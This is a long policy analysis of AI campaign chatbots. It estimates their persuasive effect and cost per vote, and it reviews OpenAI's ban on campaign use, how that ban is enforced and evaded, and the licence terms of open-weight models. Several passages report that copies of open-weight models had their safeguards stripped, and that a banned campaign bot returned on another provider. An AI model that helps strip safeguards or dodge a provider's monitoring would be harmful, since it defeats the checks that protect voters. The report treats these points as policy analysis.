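If a campaign texted 100,000 people, 5,000 to 10,000 would reply, and 500 to 2,000 of those would have a long conversation of ten texts. If that count includes the bot's texts, each side sends about five, so these conversations are about as long as those in the experiments.

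The number of votes moved is then roughly

votes moved = people texted × reply rate × share with long conversations × effect

The effect should be measured as the share of people who change their minds, rather than in points on a rating scale, and it should last until election day. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that support for in-state tuition rose by about 13 percentage points straight after the conversation and was still about 5 points higher a month later. If the effect is 5%, the campaign would gain between 25 and 100 votes.

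The estimate depends on the effect size assumed. The 21-point effect that Velez and colleagues found would mean 105 to 420 votes if everyone persuaded then voted accordingly. A third of the American effect in Lin's experiments is 1.3 points, which would mean only about 6 to 26 votes if we crudely treat each point as 1% of votes.

Reply rates make an even bigger difference, and Vector's figure of 5 to 10% may be too high. The firm's own totals of 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations come to about one conversation per hundred texts, which fits that rate only if each person received roughly five to ten texts. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that about 0.9% of the 1.1 million people who received texts from the Convos bot responded. This rate is easier to interpret because it is based on people rather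 than texts. The sponsors had chosen people they identified as undecided, so they were at least trying to reach persuadable voters.

Akillion reported a 2% response rate for nearly 71,000 texts in one campaign, according to CMOtech US. Akillion also claimed a peak rate of 4.77%, "nearly five times the industry standard", which implies a standard of about 1%. Throughout the table, 10 to 20% of the people who reply are assumed to go on to a long conversation, and 5% of those are assumed to change their vote.

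| Source of the reply rate | Replies per 100,000 people | Long conversations | Votes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, as told to NPR | 5,000–10,000 | 500–2,000 | 25–100 |
| Akillion's campaign | 2,000 | 200–400 | 10–20 |
| Wisconsin | About 900 | 90–180 | 5–9 |

At the Wisconsin rate, texting 1.1 million people would have moved about 50 to 100 votes. If even the shortest exchanges worked as well as long ones, it would have moved about 500. The liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, won easily, so even 500 votes could not have changed the result. But George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, and many local elections are decided by fewer than 50. A bot that hardly matters in a normal statewide race could decide a close school board race if enough voters there were willing to talk to it.

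The estimate also leaves out anyone the texts put off. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaign contacting them, and reports penalties both for trying to persuade them and for using AI. The study measured opinions about an imagined contact, not votes. Still, if 100,000 people received a text and one in a thousand turned against the candidate because of it, the campaign would lose 100 votes, as many as it could hope to gain in the most favourable row of the table.

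### The price of a vote

Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. They divide the cost of a conversation by its lasting effect. For the $74 figure, they spent $199.74 on Meta adverts to recruit unpaid participants and got 55 conversations. Adding about 5 cents per conversation for running the model makes $3.68 each, and dividing by the lasting effect of 0.05 gives about $74. The $48 figure comes from paying people on Prolific to talk to the chatbot, which no campaign could do on a large scale because the platform has only about 110,000 active users in the US.

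The $100 cost of persuading a voter with online video adverts that viewers can't skip depends heavily on how much of an advert's effect in a survey experiment would carry over to the real world. The researchers put that question to 12 experts, whose median answer was 14%, but cautiously used the lowest answer, 1%. They didn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, the adverts would cost only about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot's $74. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to more than $500, though that reduction may be too large for a tool that works only with people who have chosen to talk to it.

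In 2025 chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign adverts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign adverts. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But doubling a bot's persuasiveness would only halve its cost per vote, and the comparison with adverts changes much more depending on which expert's guess about adverts is used.

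The cost per vote of texting depends mainly on how many people reply. At an assumed price of 5 cents per person, excluding the vendor's setup fees, texting 100,000 people would cost $5,000. That is $50 to $200 per vote at Vector's reply rates and roughly $550 to $1,100 at Wisconsin's.

The cost per vote of canvassing is harder to estimate, because published figures for door-knocking mostly cover getting supporters to turn out rather than changing minds. On persuasion, Chen, Kalla and colleagues cite Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact had minimal effects on vote choice in general elections. If a canvasser changes almost nobody's vote, the cost per vote is enormous, and a chatbot could be cheaper even at $1,000 per vote. But the review is also a reason to doubt the chatbot's figures, which come from survey experiments, because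 effects in surveys have often been much larger than effects in real campaigns.

### What follows for bans and for consent

The same model with the same instructions will be equally persuasive whether or not the candidate approved it, unless voters can tell the difference. As a reason for a ban, persuasive power therefore applies to both authorised and unauthorised chatbots, or to neither.

At today's reply rates, persuasive power alone is a weak reason for a ban. Researchers have found that the bots are persuasive in conversation but that few people start one. A defender of the ban could reply that this may change quickly, since over a billion people already use AI and may become comfortable discussing politics with it. If half of the 100,000 people had a long conversation, the same 5% effect would move 2,500 votes, enough to decide many elections. That worry is reasonable, but a developer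 could measure how many people use the chatbots. OpenAI could allow campaign chatbots until use reaches a stated level, and restrict them after that.

The small number of votes affected gives some support to the view that consent and disclosure are enough. Accuracy is a harder problem for that view, because voters who know that a bot is a machine still can't tell which of its claims are false. Disclosure would also require a better notice than most campaigns would choose, since they have the least reason to write one that reduces the bot's persuasiveness.

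The evidence weakens one objection made on voters' behalf, that rich campaigns could buy elections with chatbots, because the bots don't clearly win more votes per dollar than adverts. The experiments don't affect the objections about private conversations and about judging the candidate in person, because those don't depend on how many votes change.

Legislators probably have time to act before candidate chatbots decide many elections, which in one way makes the case for leaving the decision to public law less urgent. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, the companies that supply them could favor one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A ban on all campaigning avoids this problem if the developer applies it to everyone.

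## Whether bans on hosted models hold

OpenAI can treat all candidates alike only if it can find the bots that break its ban. This should be possible with a hosted model, because every question and answer passes through computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. But in the cases that became public, OpenAI mostly acted against bots that reporters were already writing about, and some of those bots were soon answering voters again.

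### What a developer can see and do

Until October 2022, developers had to apply to OpenAI and wait for approval before releasing a product to the public, according to the changelog OpenAI keeps with its usage policies. Two weeks after dropping that requirement, the company stopped asking developers to register applications at all, and said it would look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods". Advance review would have helped enforce a ban on campaign chatbots, since a reviewer would hardly miss one named after a congressman. But ChatGPT came out three weeks after registration ended, and nobody could have reviewed by hand everything that people have built since.

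A developer can now stop a campaign bot at several points. It can train the model to refuse campaign requests or give it standing instructions to do so. If the model answers anyway, software can scan the traffic and pass suspicious accounts to human reviewers. Mozilla (2024), the foundation behind the Firefox browser, listed these methods and noted that OpenAI's privacy terms let the company keep API traffic for up to 30 days, partly to identify abuse.

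After a review, OpenAI can warn the customer, as it warned the linguist Savoy, or it can limit or close the account. The customer can appeal. OpenAI also employs investigators who look for patterns of misuse, including covert influence operations.

A candidate chatbot should be one of the easier violations to detect, because every conversation sends the developer's computers the system prompt naming the politician, along with voters' questions about issues such as taxes and potholes. Using a model to write a fundraising email gives the developer much less evidence.

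Even so, campaign bots are rare among all the things that customers build, and this makes automatic detection harder. Let *π* be the share of accounts that run a campaign bot, *s* the share of those that a classifier flags, and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged accounts that really run a campaign bot is then

*sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 accounts in a million run campaign bots, and that the classifier flags 95% of them and 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 190 campaign bots and about 5,000 innocent accounts, so reviewers would have to check about 27 accounts for each bot they found. A company that closed flagged accounts automatically would cut off thousands of innocent customers, probably including teachers and reporters who write about politics. Human review avoids most of those mistakes but takes time, and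 a campaign may need its bot for only a few weeks.

### What a developer cannot see

A developer can read a request without learning what it is for. A student, a city councillor and a campaign consultant might each ask for three paragraphs on why rents are rising. Under OpenAI's rule, the consultant may use the answer in a speech but not in an email to voters. The consultant chooses between them after the text has left OpenAI's computers.

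Early tests suggest that OpenAI's models did little to block campaign requests, even obvious ones. In August 2023, according to Engadget, The Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump and a case for Biden aimed at city dwellers in their twenties. ChatGPT produced both immediately. Mozilla researcher Jesse McCrosky ran a similar test on 15 January 2024, the day OpenAI announced its plans for that year's elections. Using an ordinary paid ChatGPT account and no special tricks, he produced campaign adverts tailored to several kinds of voter in about five minutes. OpenAI had not responded by the time he published the result.

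McCrosky concluded that OpenAI seemed not to be enforcing its policy, which goes a little further than his test does. He showed that the model didn't refuse, but it produced only a few adverts that nobody sent, and a company might reasonably wait for more before acting against an account. He also warned OpenAI against punishing researchers, which strict enforcement would have required in his case. OpenAI says its detection has improved since 2024, but its 2026 election statement gives no figures that would let outsiders check.

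A developer also knows less about a bot when other companies sit between the developer and the voter. A vendor may serve hundreds of clients through one account. If the vendor buys the model from a cloud reseller, the reseller holds the account and sets the terms. The Kennedy campaign's chatbot reached voters through a chain of companies like this.

### The Kennedy campaign's chatbot

In early 2024 Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign website had a chatbot that answered questions about him. The page didn't disclose which model the bot used, but reporters traced it through the site's source code to LiveChatAI, which sells customer-support chatbots to businesses, according to WIRED's *Robert F. Kennedy Jr.’s Microsoft-Powered Chatbot Is Back Online* (2024). LiveChatAI used Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI prohibited campaign uses,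 but neither Microsoft nor LiveChatAI did.

Reporters had to ask all three companies to confirm whose model it was. OpenAI told WIRED it had no indication that the campaign was building directly on its services, and suggested that LiveChatAI might be getting a model through Microsoft. LiveChatAI's co-founder, Emre Elbeyoglu, said the company used several models, including Llama, Mistral and OpenAI's, and declined to discuss a client. Microsoft confirmed the next day that the bot ran on its Azure service.

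The bot mostly described Kennedy in the third person, so it was not strictly a candidate chatbot, though OpenAI's ban covers any public-facing campaign chatbot. WIRED asked several times whether vaccines cause autism, and each time the bot answered that Kennedy believes there is a link. One reply attributed to him the claim that "abundant science" connects mercury in vaccines to conditions including autism. Large studies have found no such link. The bot reported Kennedy's views accurately but was misleading about medicine, so a company that forbids only deception would have to decide which kind of accuracy it requires.

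The answer about voter registration is harder to defend. The reporters, who lived in New York and Alabama, asked how to register to vote, and the bot sent them to a page about registering with Kennedy's We the People Party in California. The campaign said it had built the bot as an interactive FAQ to help volunteers with the rules for getting Kennedy onto the ballot. That may explain the answer, but any voter could have asked the same question on the public website. The underlying models were also unreliable on this subject. WIRED cites a Proof News test in which five popular models answered voting questions inaccurately more than half the time.

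Microsoft found no violation. It said that OpenAI's terms of service did not bind Microsoft's customers, and that its own limited testing showed answers with "appropriate caveats to help prevent misinformation", presumably phrases such as "Bobby has stated". Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, an earlier set of rules, limited the service to approved business customers who had registered. But Microsoft doesn't learn much about a chatbot builder's clients by approving the builder.

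Microsoft gave its answer on a Friday. On Sunday 3 March the chat window on Kennedy's site read "Chatbot not found", and by Monday afternoon the bot was back. None of the four parties explained the outage to WIRED. Jackson and Harper wrote a year later that OpenAI had suspended the bot and that it came back on another provider's model. Their account fits the timing, and LiveChatAI had other models available. If they are right, OpenAI could cut off a bot that used its model through a reseller, but the campaign was without the bot for only about a day.

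OpenAI has since added a rule that, from 20 November 2026, requires platforms to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. The rule does not apply merely because an application uses the models to power its own features, and a company like LiveChatAI could plausibly argue that it sells such an application. It is also unclear whether the rule changes anything for Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models to its own customers on its own terms.

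### VIC and AI Steve

Victor Miller's bot in Cheyenne was a much simpler target. Miller, who worked for the local library, built VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) himself with OpenAI's tools and promised to carry out its decisions as its "meat avatar". He was open about all of this, and VIC didn't imitate anyone, so OpenAI had no grounds to object over deception or lack of consent. OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois cited only the policy against political campaigning.

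OpenAI had told the local newspaper that it had taken action, but VIC was still running when Miller opened it for an interview on 13 June 2024, according to the Wyoming Tribune Eagle's *OpenAI to pull the plug on AI mayor candidate*. When Miller asked VIC whether OpenAI had shut it down yet, it responded with advice to follow OpenAI's terms of service and perhaps discuss his concerns with the company.

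The public version then disappeared, but Miller told CNN that VIC still worked in his own ChatGPT account. He planned to take it and a microphone to a Cheyenne library so voters could question it aloud. OpenAI seems to have removed the public version without closing Miller's account.

Miller had said he would move VIC to another company's model if necessary, but he was able to build a second version on the same OpenAI service. *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) reports that it worked identically. "Sam Altman has not found me in the dark corridors of OpenAI just yet," Miller told Thier. GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election* also reports that he relaunched VIC without punishment. On 20 August he received 327 of the 11,036 votes cast and finished fourth of six.

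Miller's remark to Thier appeared two days after the vote, so OpenAI may not have known about the second version while he was campaigning. But the company had already called his bot a violation, newspapers across the country had covered him, and he wore VIC's listening device at a campaign event that August. If OpenAI checked on him again, it either missed the new version or chose not to act.

OpenAI told CNN that it had also acted against AI Steve, Steve Endacott's avatar in Brighton. His website kept running without ChatGPT, which suggests that his company, Neural Voice, had another model available. A year later, Neural Voice used an OpenAI model again to build AI Mark. To apply its ban consistently, OpenAI had to distinguish the two chatbots by whether their politicians were running for office at the time.

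### Candidates' payments and the election operations centre

In September 2026 The Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions, two of them for advertising. All 39 could be complying with OpenAI's rules, which allow campaigns to buy subscriptions and use them for most kinds of office work.

OpenAI is partly responsible for the confusion. Its election statement forbids only scaled messaging and allows other campaign work, but its formal policy forbids "any use" for political campaigning (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). A treasurer who read only the policy might conclude that the subscription itself was a violation.

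The two payments for advertising are more suggestive of a breach, because OpenAI forbids campaigns from using its models to personalise adverts. But the company lets them brainstorm slogans, and a staff member who did only that might still have filed the cost under advertising. To know whether either campaign broke the rule, somebody would have to read its staff's prompts and find out how they used the answers.

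The Post's number is also a poor guide to how many campaigns use OpenAI's models. A candidate's spending report may list a payment to a consultant without showing which software the consultant uses, and volunteers can work from their own accounts. OpenAI could learn more by comparing its customer records with the public list of candidates to see which accounts to check, but it would probably find mostly permitted office work.

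In late October 2026, OpenAI opened an Election Operations Center. Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* that the center focuses on keeping OpenAI's models from acting in a rogue way and stopping people from using them in violation of its terms. It was to stay open until officials had counted all the votes. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, said it would bring the company's teams together to respond quickly and "enforce our policies as people head to the polls" (WPXI, *OpenAI launches election operations center to combat misinformation*, 2026).

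Bringing the teams together addresses a weakness, since a two-week review is useless in the last week of a campaign. But Lawson's examples were about reliable voting information and deepfakes. OpenAI had its image tools respond to requests for pictures of, say, long voting lines with cartoons, so that nobody could pass them off as photographs. It had also begun to put invisible watermarks in the images its products generate, but neither measure helps anyone identify a text chatbot.

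The centre also opened late for a ban on campaign bots. Vector Political had sent millions of texts by July. If a vendor like that used OpenAI's models, most of its conversations would have happened before the centre opened.

OpenAI's monitoring in 2024 was aimed mainly at covert influence operations. In its election updates that year, the company said it had seen no evidence of such operations about the US election "attracting viral engagement" or building lasting audiences through its models. This doesn't show how many ordinary campaigns were running chatbots, because a campaign that speaks in its own name isn't a covert operation.

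### What other hosted services allow

WIRED wrote in March 2024 that OpenAI was the only major developer to explicitly prohibit campaigning, but Anthropic also had a ban at the time. Anthropic has since loosened its policy, and most other large companies never adopted a general campaign ban.

Microsoft's rules are the most detailed. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct for business customers forbids chatbots that are "personas of specific people without their explicit consent". A text bot that answers as a consenting candidate therefore seems to be allowed, if it discloses that it is an AI system. But the code also forbids customers to simulate the voice or image of politicians or government officials, "even with their consent".

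Under this code, Dean.Bot would fail on two counts, because it copied Phillips's voice and its makers had not shown that he agreed. Kennedy's bot would probably pass, since it answered in text and his own campaign released it. In a separate policy, Microsoft bans "deceptive generative AI election content", which does not cover honest campaigning.

Microsoft's code also forbids customers to let their own users create chatbots "without oversight". Read plainly, this makes a vendor like LiveChatAI responsible for watching what its clients build. That makes sense because the vendor knows its clients better than Microsoft or OpenAI can. But the vendor would lose a client by enforcing the ban, so it has a financial reason not to.

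If Microsoft still holds that its customers aren't bound by OpenAI's terms, a campaign could get an OpenAI model from Microsoft for a bot that OpenAI itself would refuse, even if both companies offered the same model.

Google, Meta and xAI say less. Bernard reports that Google's election page points to its policies against deception in search, advertising and YouTube, but does not discuss how Google prevents people from making deceptive content with its model, Gemini. Google's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* offers campaigns training in "using AI responsibly", so Google evidently expects them to use AI. Meta's election statement covers labels on AI-generated adverts and rules against interference, but Bernard found nothing in it about safeguards for its chatbot, Meta AI, or its Llama models.

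Bernard also found in June 2026 that xAI had no clear election policies, and cites a report that its chatbot would readily endorse candidates. The company now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. In its policy from 14 August (SpaceXSI, 2026), it promises customers as much control as possible if their use is lawful, responsible and "safe for humanity", and says it may suspend or terminate accounts that break the rules.

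| Company | General approach | Text bot that the candidate has authorised and labelled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Campaign ban | Forbidden |
| Perplexity | Campaign ban, according to Bernard | Apparently forbidden |
| Microsoft | Consent and deception rules, with a ban on copying politicians' voices or images | Allowed on a plain reading |
| Anthropic | Deception rule | Allowed on a plain reading, while its answers are true |
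| Google | Policies against deception; training for campaigns | No campaign ban in its election statements |
| Meta | Election rules mainly for adverts and social media | No stated rule for its AI products in its election statement |
| SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) | No clear election policy as of June 2026 | Unclear |

### What partial enforcement achieves

OpenAI's ban has had the most effect on Delphi, which had other clones to protect and gave up political clients after the Dean.Bot suspension. Miller, who risked little more than a ChatGPT account, rebuilt his bot. Most campaigns are probably closer to Miller's position, because they wind down after the vote and then have little use for an account. The threat of losing an account therefore works better on vendors than on campaigns, because vendors hope to sell to other clients after the election.

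Even a short interruption can hurt a campaign if it comes just before a vote. OpenAI suspended Delphi four days before the New Hampshire primary, which left almost no time to build and test a replacement. A campaign that expects this might decide not to rely on a bot at all. The Kennedy campaign lost its bot for about a day in March, but that can't have mattered much because the general election was eight months away.

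The public cases probably make enforcement look more dependent on the press than it is. Dean.Bot, VIC and AI Steve had all attracted reporters, but nobody would have heard about an obscure bot that OpenAI closed quietly. Savoy's warning shows that the company sometimes acts without prompting from the press. Outsiders could judge this better if OpenAI published how many campaign accounts it had warned and closed, and how it had found them.

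If enforcement depends on press coverage as much as it seems to, it will be uneven. Reporters look closely at a presidential candidate's bot and rarely at one in a school board race. This weakens the argument that a campaign ban treats everyone equally. OpenAI has the same rule for all candidates, but those who are well known or seek publicity are more likely to get caught.

The ban may also remove the wrong bots first. Outsiders can easily find and report an authorised chatbot on a candidate's website, but they may never see one that texts selected voters. If a company closes mainly the bots it hears about, a larger share of the remaining bots will be ones that text voters privately. The ban also gives honest campaigns a reason not to disclose which model they use.

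A rule against deception is also hard to enforce, but an honest campaign would have a reason to register its bot with the developer, name its vendor and hand over the bot's instructions, because doing so would get it permission. Reviewers could then concentrate on unregistered political bots. Under a ban on campaign bots, a campaign that registered its bot would be admitting that it had broken the rule.

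Defenders of the ban can fairly say that stopping some bots is better than stopping none, and that the visible ones may reach the most people and encourage imitators. This argument is stronger if campaigns can't turn to another provider. In early 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic both refused campaigns, yet Kennedy's bot was back within about a day. Anthropic and Microsoft now appear to accept authorised text bots, so OpenAI can more easily avoid being associated with a campaign's chatbot than prevent voters from using it.

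## When campaigns run open-weight models themselves

A campaign that can't get an account with a hosted service can download an open-weight model and build its bot on that. Dean.Bot's backers turned to this option in January 2024, before OpenAI suspended Delphi's account. The models they could download then were far weaker than today's, so a campaign now gives up much less by switching if OpenAI refuses it.

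### What the developer can still do

When a campaign or its vendor runs a downloaded model, voters' questions go only to machines that the campaign or vendor owns or rents. OpenAI has released open-weight models called gpt-oss, and it says on its help page that it receives no data from copies people run themselves unless they choose to share it. A voter could report a candidate's bot through OpenAI's form for content that breaks its policies, but OpenAI would have no transcripts to read and no account to close. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can't revoke access after release, and that a determined attacker could retrain a model to stop it from refusing requests.

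Developers do build part of their policy into the model itself. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers train their models on human feedback, partly to make forbidden content less likely. Meta aimed this training for Llama 2 at risks such as crime, hate and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. Campaigning was not on that list, and such training would do little to stop a bot from explaining a candidate's housing plan.

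People can also undo the training. Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. A day later, KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reported that versions with the safeguards bypassed were circulating on Hugging Face, a website that distributes open-weight models.

A campaign can also pay another company to run an open-weight model for it. Many companies offer this service and charge by use, and Amazon and the Chinese developer Moonshot both sell access to models that they also give away. A campaign that buys access this way has an account that the hosting company can close. But the host sets its own terms, and the developer may have no say in them.

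When a campaign runs a chatbot on its own machines, no outside company can see every conversation, as the AI developer could if it hosted the bot. The bot still needs a way to reach voters, so mobile carriers can block its texts and a web host can take down its page. The laws on disclosure, fraud and artificial voices apply to it as they would to a bot on ChatGPT.

### What the licences allow

A developer that gives its model away can still attach conditions to the licence, which is the legal permission to copy and use the model.

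Meta's conditions for its Llama models come closest to the view that consent and disclosure are enough. In its use policy for Llama 3, Meta forbids "impersonating another individual without consent, authorization, or legal right" and presenting the model's output as written by a human. The Llama 4 text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of software licences, contains the same two clauses. Meta also prohibits disinformation and defamation, but does not ban campaigning in general.

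Under these terms, a candidate's own campaign could build a labelled bot that speaks as her. Supporters would need her consent or a legal right to imitate her, such as a right to parody. A consultant whose bot claimed to be human would break the rules. It is less clear whether a bot that never says if it is human "represents" its texts as human-written.

MIT and Apache 2.0, two standard software licences, contain no such restrictions. The MIT wording, which Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) reproduces, lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction" as long as copies carry the licence notice. Apache 2.0 doesn't limit the purpose of use either. This is deliberate, because the standard definition of open source, listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), rules out discrimination against "fields of endeavor". A developer that banned campaigning in its licence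 could therefore no longer call the model open source.

Developers have recently added licence conditions that protect their income rather than voters. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a survey of mostly Chinese licences, reports that a company selling access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any twelve months. A texting firm sells campaigns a finished service rather than access to the model, so the rule probably wouldn't apply to it, whatever it earned.

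Moonshot AI's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has a licence named after it, according to the company's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. If Moonshot has kept the terms of K3's licence, the new licence does not prevent a campaign from building a candidate chatbot.

Amazon sets a similar revenue threshold for Ergo and adds a use policy. KIberblick's summary of that policy mentions bans on fraud and on deliberately bypassing the safeguards, but no rule about elections or impersonation. Amazon also states that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, which include AI systems meant to influence votes. Once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, a European party that built its bot on Ergo would have to show on its own that the model was suitable.

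OpenAI's ban apparently doesn't cover its own open-weight models, gpt-oss. The ban is in the policies for OpenAI's services, and somebody who runs gpt-oss on a rented machine isn't using one of those services. OpenAI offers gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 license, with a separate usage policy. When it released the models in August 2025, that policy was only a couple of sentences long. It asked users to obey applicable law and didn't ban campaign use. So a candidate whom OpenAI turns away can build the same bot with gpt-oss.

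| Model | Terms | Campaigning | Imitating a candidate who hasn't agreed | Claiming to be human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and 4 | Meta's licence and use policy | No general ban | Forbidden without a legal right | Forbidden |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | No ban | No rule | No rule |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | No ban | No rule | No rule |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's licence | No reported ban | No reported rule | No reported rule |
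| Ergo | Amazon's licence and use policy | No reported ban | Forbidden if it amounts to fraud | Forbidden if it amounts to fraud |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy | No ban | Whatever the law forbids | Whatever the law forbids |

Even Meta's clauses are hard to enforce. Meta would first have to discover that a bot runs on Llama, which voters can't tell from its answers. OpenAI suspended Delphi in one evening, but if Meta withdrew the licence and sued, the election would probably be over before a court acted.

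### How good the substitute is

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap will keep growing by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

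Epoch AI, a research group, puts open-weight models' average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, so the public scores may somewhat overstate how capable open-weight models are.

Most of this gap concerns work that a candidate chatbot never does. Amazon (2026) compares Ergo with closed models. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Ergo scored 86.2, slightly above Fable 5.2 at 84.4 and below Claude Opus 5.5 at 90.8. Answering a voter's question about a bypass is a short task, in which the bot writes a paragraph from a few passages that the software has already found.

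Campaigns have managed with models much weaker than today's best. Mark Sewards' bot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already a year old. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a small Llama model to show that persuasion doesn't require a large one either.

A stronger model would probably help most with the failures that embarrassed Sewards. It might be better at recognising when the candidate's documents don't cover a subject, and at staying in its role when someone spends an hour trying to make it misbehave. But the bot's instructions also matter, and a campaign can add a second check. OpenAI's help page describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that judge text against a policy the user writes. A campaign could use one of them to flag any answer that takes a position outside the published platform, though no developer would make it do so.

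### What 30,000 conversations would cost

Vector Political reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations in the first half of 2026. The cost of running a model for the higher number is roughly

cost = conversations × answers per conversation × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Companies charge by the token, which is a fragment of a word. Suppose the bot gives ten answers in each conversation. For each answer, the model reads 4,000 tokens of instructions, retrieved passages and earlier messages, and writes 500 tokens, including any reasoning the voter doesn't see. At that rate, 30,000 conversations use 1.2 billion input tokens and 150 million output tokens.

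TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. KIberblick gives Amazon's price for Ergo as $1 for input and $3 for output. The table's prices for leading closed models are estimates based on Kimi's price and a September figure from Mozilla, which put leading open-weight models at 30% to 60% of the price of the closed models they trailed. The rental prices for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run the models, are assumptions.

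| Model and where it runs | Price used | Cost of 30,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, closed, hosted | $0.15 and $0.60, its launch price in 2024 | $270 |
| Leading closed model, hosted | Kimi's price divided by 0.6 or 0.3 | $6,500–13,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hosted by Moonshot | $2 and $10 | $3,900 |
| Ergo, hosted by Amazon | $1 and $3 | $1,650 |
| gpt-oss-120b on one rented GPU for 30 days | $2.50 an hour | $1,800 |
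| Ergo on eight rented GPUs for 30 days | $4 an hour for each GPU | $23,000 |

Chen, Kalla and colleagues paid about 5 cents per conversation to run the model in their experiments. At that rate, 30,000 conversations would cost about $1,500.

A campaign that rents whole machines pays for them even when nobody is using the chatbot. Over 30 days, 300,000 answers average only about seven a minute, so eight GPUs would be idle most of the time. *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026) also finds that running Ergo oneself costs more than renting it, and that businesses accept the extra expense to keep their data to themselves. A campaign might accept it for the same reason, since voters may tell its chatbot about their health or their votes.

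The model is a small part of the budget. Vector sent 2.5 million texts to get its conversations. At an assumed one cent each, the texts would have cost $25,000, which is more than any model cost in the table. A week of an engineer's time could also cost more than the cheaper models. A campaign that OpenAI refuses can therefore switch models without spending much more, and it might save money if it had been using one of OpenAI's most expensive models.

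### Which models the vendors use

The vendors behind this year's text bots have mostly not disclosed which models they use. NPR's report on Vector Political, Convos and Akillion doesn't name the model behind any of them. It describes Akillion as a platform on which people run "their own" language models, which could mean open-weight models or customised versions of hosted ones.

The earlier bots whose models are known, such as Chat2024 and Colin Allred's puppy bot, mostly used hosted closed models, though the Kennedy campaign's vendor also had open-weight models available.

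Vendors have good reason not to disclose which models they use, since one that used OpenAI's would be admitting a violation. A vendor can also switch models from one day to the next, because the persona and the candidate's documents are stored outside the model, and voters would probably not notice. As a result, nobody outside these companies can say how many campaign bots run on open-weight models.

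### Whether a ban deters campaigns or moves them

Opponents of a ban can argue that it only moves candidate chatbots to systems with fewer safeguards. A developer that hosts the model can at least look for bots that tell voters the wrong polling day. If the campaign runs the model itself, only the campaign or its vendor monitors the bot, and either can remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

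Suppose that a share *d* of the campaigns a developer refuses go on to run their bots on unmonitored models, and that each such bot does *k* times as much harm as it would have done on the hosted model. If the other campaigns give up, the ban reduces harm only when

*dk* < 1

If an unmonitored bot does twice the harm of a monitored one, the ban helps only if fewer than half of the refused campaigns switch to open-weight models. Nobody has measured the harm ratio, *k*, or the share of campaigns that switch. But *k* may be high even if the open-weight model is just as good as the developer's, because the campaigns that switch aren't a random sample. A consultant who plans to deceive voters expects trouble from any developer and has the most reason to avoid monitoring, while a careful campaign may obey the ban and go without a chatbot.

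The inequality leaves out a third possibility, which is probably the most common today. A campaign that OpenAI refuses can take an authorised text bot to Anthropic or Microsoft, whose rules appear to allow it. That is much easier than running a model itself, and it keeps the bot on a monitored system. So OpenAI's ban alone probably pushes few honest campaigns onto their own machines. If every hosted service adopted the same ban, many more campaigns would be left with only open-weight models. Defenders of bans want other companies to adopt them, but the displacement argument gets stronger as more companies do.

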